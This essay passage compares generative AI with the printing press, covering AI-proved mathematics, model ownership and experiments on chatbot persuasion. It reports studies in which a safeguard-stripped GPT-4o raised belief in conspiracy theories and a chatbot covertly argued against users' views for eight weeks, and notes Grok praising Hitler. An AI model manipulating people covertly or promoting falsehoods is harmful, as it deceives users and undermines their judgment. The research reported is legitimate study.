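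Texts can vary in wording without varying in opinion. A bookseller in 1600 stocked many titles that disagreed with one another, and the copies of each title were nearly the same. Chatbot users could end up with the reverse, a thousand differently worded answers that all make the same points. They would then no longer be reading the same text, but they still wouldn't see other opinions. Farrell and Shalizi describe another possibility, in which small changes in a question produce radically different advice. A model might well do both, making the same points in response to familiar questions and giving inconsistent advice on unusual ones.

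Experiments can separate these cases by comparing what answers claim rather than how they are phrased. The most useful experiment would ask people with and without a model the same open question, count the distinct positions in each group, and repeat this with several models. Even clear evidence of convergence would not prove that AI is unlike print, because print probably strengthened established learning in China. The profusion that the op-ed credits to the press occurred in Europe, where many printers competed for readers under many governments.

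### Machine-made mathematics

A printing press only copies existing texts, but AI models can now generate new ones, including proofs of theorems that were in no book. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that the resulting manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372, roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid products.

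About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for people new to such claims, explains that somebody must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

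The post's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, by which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass. OpenAI's release has a related problem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary.

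A Lean proof is extremely strong evidence if the theorem is stated correctly. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in Lean. Mathematicians tested it with a checker that came with its own proof of correctness, as the checker's creator describes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

This weakens the op-ed's contrast with Enlightenment science, in which people could test and teach knowledge at each step. Nobody can follow how the model found a Lean proof, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can check every step of the proof itself. Its validity doesn't depend on a trustworthy author, so missing provenance matters less too. Most subjects have no equivalent check, and no program can test an account of the causes of the Reformation, for example, line by line.

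In mathematics, explaining AI results has not kept up with checking them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, discuss OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. These seven specialists in formal proof see little doubt that the solution is correct, yet call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They also find most of the write-ups in the October release impenetrable. The op-ed predicted this split between knowledge and understanding, and here it appears in a field where knowledge is about as secure as it can be. The split isn't inevitable, though. Avigad and colleagues praise earlier AI work on the unit distance conjecture and on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians have built on.

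Mathematicians now openly disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) denies that the release advances mathematics at all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion". The company has promised to fund workshops on understanding such results. The Association seems to go too far, because other mathematicians can rely on a proved theorem before they understand it, and they know that looking for a clearer proof is not a waste of time. But a library of theorems that only machines can use would not serve human readers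 as printed books do.

A correct proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit for its ideas. Readers can trust a proof without knowing where it came from, but the people whose work went into it may still want to know. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covered complaints in August that OpenAI's earlier results had broken academic norms. The company replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. According to Avigad and colleagues, the Navier–Stokes result also caused anger over credit and where the ideas came from.

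### Are models still like a press?

The mathematics complicates the view that large models are not agents. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues argued that these models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that building bigger ones would not change this. In a blog post, Shalizi more bluntly denied that the models reason or plan, and expected them to provide "stored and accumulated intellect" where others hoped for creative intelligence. Shalizi noted in a footnote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve feats beyond any individual mind. Shalizi had no idea what feats, if any, large models might achieve, but added that "maybe we'll find out."

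It took eighteen months. The October results make it very hard to argue that models do not reason. Farrell and Shalizi's May 2026 warning that such models do worse with "anything genuinely novel" also needs an exception, at least for fields where a computer can check the work.

Defenders of the 2025 view still have a good reply, drawn mostly from their earlier writings. The model learned its mathematics from what people had written, and people chose the problems. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi called it a "category error" to see large models as *self-motivated* agents in the making, and a proof that somebody asked for is no evidence of self-motivation. The defenders also never claimed that cultural technologies can only repeat what they are given. The Science article suggested using models as maps to explore unknown territory, and in his March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*,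 Shalizi described generative AI as "Information Retrieval and Synthesis". Underwood points out that writing began as an echo of speech and later made possible the novel, the index and the scientific paper.

This reply saves the classification but makes the comparison with printing less useful. Printing gave Tycho two sets of planetary tables, which he then compared. A model that proves a theorem also does some of the work Tycho did himself. If "cultural technology" covers both the press and such a model, the category is too broad to infer AI's effects from those of the press. A scientific discipline may be a closer match for the model, since it both preserves knowledge and adds to it.

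## The prediction: what happens to authority and social order

People who expect AI to weaken established authorities usually have Luther in mind, and Rubin did find that cities with early presses were more likely to turn Protestant. But some of Europe's other authorities gained from print, so a prediction about AI has to specify which authority will lose. Before printing reached Italy in the late 1460s, the median university professor there earned about as much as a skilled worker. Afterwards professors' pay rose sharply, most of all in scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, who describe this in an article for LSE Business Review, think print changed how scholars made their reputations.

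### Who owns the machines

In 1469 the government of Venice gave John of Speyer, a German printer, a five-year monopoly on printing, which applied only in Venetian territory. The monopoly lapsed when he died a few months later, and by the end of the century Venice was Europe's leading centre of printing.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks AI has escaped control in the same way. His *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024) calls the press an open-source technology, meaning a design that others can copy and improve. It cites an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source generative models on the software platform GitHub. Wheeler argues that nobody can dictate the behaviour of thousands of models, so governments should oversee AI's effects instead of the technology itself.

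The secret of casting type spread only as the men who knew it moved to other towns, so the press was not really open-source. AI know-how spreads in a similar way. A few thousand researchers move among the leading companies, according to *Are you there Grok?*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument. The cost of equipment differs more. A printer's equipment cost several years of a craftsman's wages, whereas training one of the strongest AI models takes so many specialised chips that only the largest companies and states can afford it.

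Wheeler's case is stronger for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without asking anyone. Running a model is also getting much cheaper, and The Argument's essayist notes that a single workstation can now handle older models. But most people who download an open-weight model could not train its successor.

The companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. A printer made money only by selling copies, but a company can profit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research. OpenAI used one of these unreleased models for its October mathematics. Wheeler's description therefore fits the weaker models much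 better than the strongest.

### Competition among printers

Control of the presses also mattered in the sixteenth century. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) classified all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600 as more Protestant or more Catholic, based on the wording of their long titles. Cities with more competing printing firms in 1517, the year of Luther's theses, later produced more Protestant material, about 20 per cent more for each additional firm. The link was strongest where city governments had the least autonomy.

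Printers might have gathered in towns that were already restless, so Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, looked at what happened after printers died. A death changes a local market at a time unrelated to the townspeople's religion. The relationship still held, and they attribute it to price competition. When one more firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 per cent. Printers who could no longer earn much on price looked for material their rivals didn't have, and religious controversy supplied plenty of it. The cities where Protestant ideas spread most were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public education and poor relief.

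The small number of AI companies doesn't mean that AI will leave authority alone. A competitive town in 1517 might have had only two or three printers, and there are more leading AI firms than that. But AI companies seem to lack variety. The Argument's essayist points out that they train their models on overlapping text and towards expert consensus, and hire from the same small group of researchers. When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek the same 15 questions, the answers from all three tended to reflect liberal, secular values, even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them.

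Elon Musk's company xAI tried to be different by telling its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. The company reversed many of the changes, and Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning in one analysis. This difficulty may be temporary. The essayist allows that a sustained effort, backed by a few hundred million dollars, might produce a useful model with other politics.

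### The case for shared facts

The essayist in The Argument makes the opposite prediction from this sameness, that a handful of AI systems may pull people back towards shared facts. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, and people on the social network X ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a claim is true. Newspapers, academic publishers and Wikipedia make up an outsized share of the training text. The essayist thinks models' mistakes usually favour mainstream views over fringe ones.

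The essay also treats print as a precedent for this. It cites the historian James Simpson, who argues that printing allowed much tighter central surveillance of what people wrote and helped London English displace other varieties. Defenders of the Luther story tend not to mention these effects.

The essay's best figures concern web searches. The Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that people were half as likely to click a link when an AI summary appeared above the results, and that they ended their session after 26 per cent of such pages, against 16 per cent of pages without one. In a later study, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54 to 72 per cent when summaries appeared. These figures show that people stop at the summary, but they don't show that people believe it or that two people who word a question differently come away with the same facts.

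The essayist anticipates a related objection, that users can get a model to argue for anything, and replies that print also produced divergent content while institutions controlled what reached the press, a role AI companies now play. That is a reasonable point about production, but shared facts depend on what people read. The search figures also suggest that expert consensus could keep its influence while the organisations that produce it lose income, if models repeat what newspapers and journals report but send them fewer readers.

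### Experiments on belief

Some experiments support the hope that AI can help people agree on facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In one experiment with 903 people, some then discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, while others chatted about something unrelated. Average confidence fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second.

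In another experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did framing the exchange as a debate. But when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The effect was still large among people with little trust in AI. These participants seem to have responded mainly to arguments they could read, whereas Kissinger and his co-authors feared that people would defer to a machine whose reasoning they could not inspect.

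The approach also works on recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when there was little evidence to counter them. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots could bring Americans closer together on the Ukraine war and immigration. In one of the two experiments, polarization fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

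A chatbot can spread a false belief about as well as it can correct one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised their belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut this to about 4.6. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. So whether chatbots move people towards shared facts depends heavily on how companies train the models and who writes the instructions.

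That gives a lot of influence to whoever controls a persuasive model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive the best models are, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a test with real money, people with a £1 bonus to keep or give to Save the Children gave about 21p more than a control group after talking to AI, and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

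AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

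Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could concentrate influence. Rich organisations could buy the most persuasive models, or, where everyone has access, AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. The choice of model does seem to matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements and found that the models were more persuasive overall, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But Hackenburg and colleagues also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals, which is closer to what pamphlets did for Luther.

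These experiments all put people in conversations designed to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved their views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21. In another experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable shift when people simply used a model for information.

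The eight-week result is good evidence against the fear that a few companies could quietly steer opinion. It also casts some doubt on the hope that everyday use will bring people together. Still, someone who asks Grok whether a claim is true wants an answer, unlike someone who meets arguments they didn't ask for, and eight weeks is a short time. Persuasion on the scale seen in the laboratory has not yet appeared outside it. Tadepalli (2026) looked for it in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found no evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence.

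A shared authority also needs people on both sides to accept it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Politicians therefore have an easy way to weaken an AI system's standing, though most of the persuasive effect remained.

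### Pace

Ada Palmer's view that generative AI is one stage of a single computer revolution also implies a timetable. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer 2023) describes print as arriving in stages too: bulky Bibles in 1450, pocket-sized books forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. By this count, the two revolutions have moved at broadly similar speeds. Luther's theses came sixty-seven years after 1450, and ChatGPT came about forty-five years after the first mass-market personal computers.

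ChatGPT spread far faster than the press. It reached those 900 million weekly users within four years, whereas many of Europe's largest cities still had no press after fifty. But nearly all of its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Similarly, Luther's pamphlets travelled quickly because printers and booksellers had spent decades building up the trade. Fast adoption is therefore roughly what one would expect if Palmer is right.

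The possibility that AI will speed up its own development is harder to fit into the comparison with the printing press. A model that can prove new theorems can probably also help with research on its successor, so each generation could reduce the time needed to develop the next.

Printing has no close parallel to AI that could improve itself. Printers published technical books, but a press could not design a better press, and the basic design changed little before about 1800. Palmer expected in 2023 that this revolution would be faster than print's, but if AI does come to drive its own improvement, even the past few decades of computing may be a poor guide to the next few years.

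### Lessons from the laws of print

People draw at least three policy lessons from print, one of which is that resistance fails. Wheeler uses the heading "Resistance is futile" and quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, who warned that the clergy must root out printing or printing would root them out. But the story comes from John Foxe, a Protestant writing about a Catholic opponent, so it is the winning side's account of the vicar's fears.

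The Catholic Church's attempts to control printing had mixed results. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval, but two years later printers were selling Luther's writings. Rome issued its first Index of Prohibited Books in 1559 and maintained the list until 1966. In 1616 it suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth pending corrections, which it published in 1620. The astronomer Owen Gingerich examined hundreds of surviving copies and found that owners had made the corrections in more than half of those in Italy but in hardly any elsewhere.

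Control of printing failed across Europe largely because many printers worked under many governments. People who download open-weight models are also numerous and live under many governments, so Wheeler's advice to oversee effects is sensible for them. But only a few companies train the strongest models, in very large data centres, and a government could still supervise those companies directly.

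The history of printing gives little support to the lesson that progress requires disorder. Wars of religion followed the Reformation, but nobody has shown that Kepler's tables depended on them, and no one has identified any benefit from the witch-hunting manuals. The people who suffered were also not the people who benefited two centuries later. Even the fairly hopeful essayist in The Argument concedes that later generations might look back fondly on an AI era that was unpleasant to live through.

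The novelist Ken Liu, speaking with Palmer (Liu and colleagues), distrusts this kind of talk because he thinks people often invoke history to make their use of power look legitimate. Venice did so when it stole the body of St Mark from Alexandria to prove itself a great Christian city. Someone who calls a change inevitable can dismiss complaints by claiming to be only an agent of history. Palmer adds that telling history as the work of great forces leaves no one, except perhaps economists, with any choices.

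The objection is fair, but the comparison can also serve as a warning. Altman at least treated the outcome as open in his remark to the senators. Palmer uses print to argue for preparation in a 2023 essay. People now know that earlier information revolutions threatened the livelihoods of scribes, quill-makers and typists, so they can arrange safety nets and retraining in advance. Wheeler talks of futility but still wants governments to create new expert agencies.

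The best supported of these lessons is that societies must build new institutions, but print's institutions came slowly. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor interviewed in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, says that people did not trust early print because anyone could publish a pamphlet and its origin was unclear, so they relied on people they knew. He says print became commonplace only around 1600, with the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper. He doubts that controlling AI is the right aim and would rather bring the humanities into the discussion.

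Some of the institutions that made print trustworthy were created for other purposes. In 1546 Henry VIII ordered printers of English books to include their own name, the author's name and the date. He wanted to know whom to punish, but the rule also let readers see where a book came from. London's Stationers' Company policed printing for the crown in return for a near-monopoly. After the licensing law lapsed in 1695, booksellers pressed for a new kind of protection, and the copyright act of 1710 gave authors rights for fourteen years, renewable once. Scientific journals began in 1665, but the Royal Society did not start collecting written referees' reports until the 1830s, and *Nature* did not make peer review compulsory until 1973.

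These arrangements suit AI output that somebody publishes, such as OpenAI's mathematical papers, but they do little to check an answer that only one person sees. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models. In print, the author, the printer and the referee were usually different people with different interests. The company that trains a chatbot does much of the work of all three. Outside checks on private answers would have to come from new institutions, which would probably have to develop much faster than print's did.
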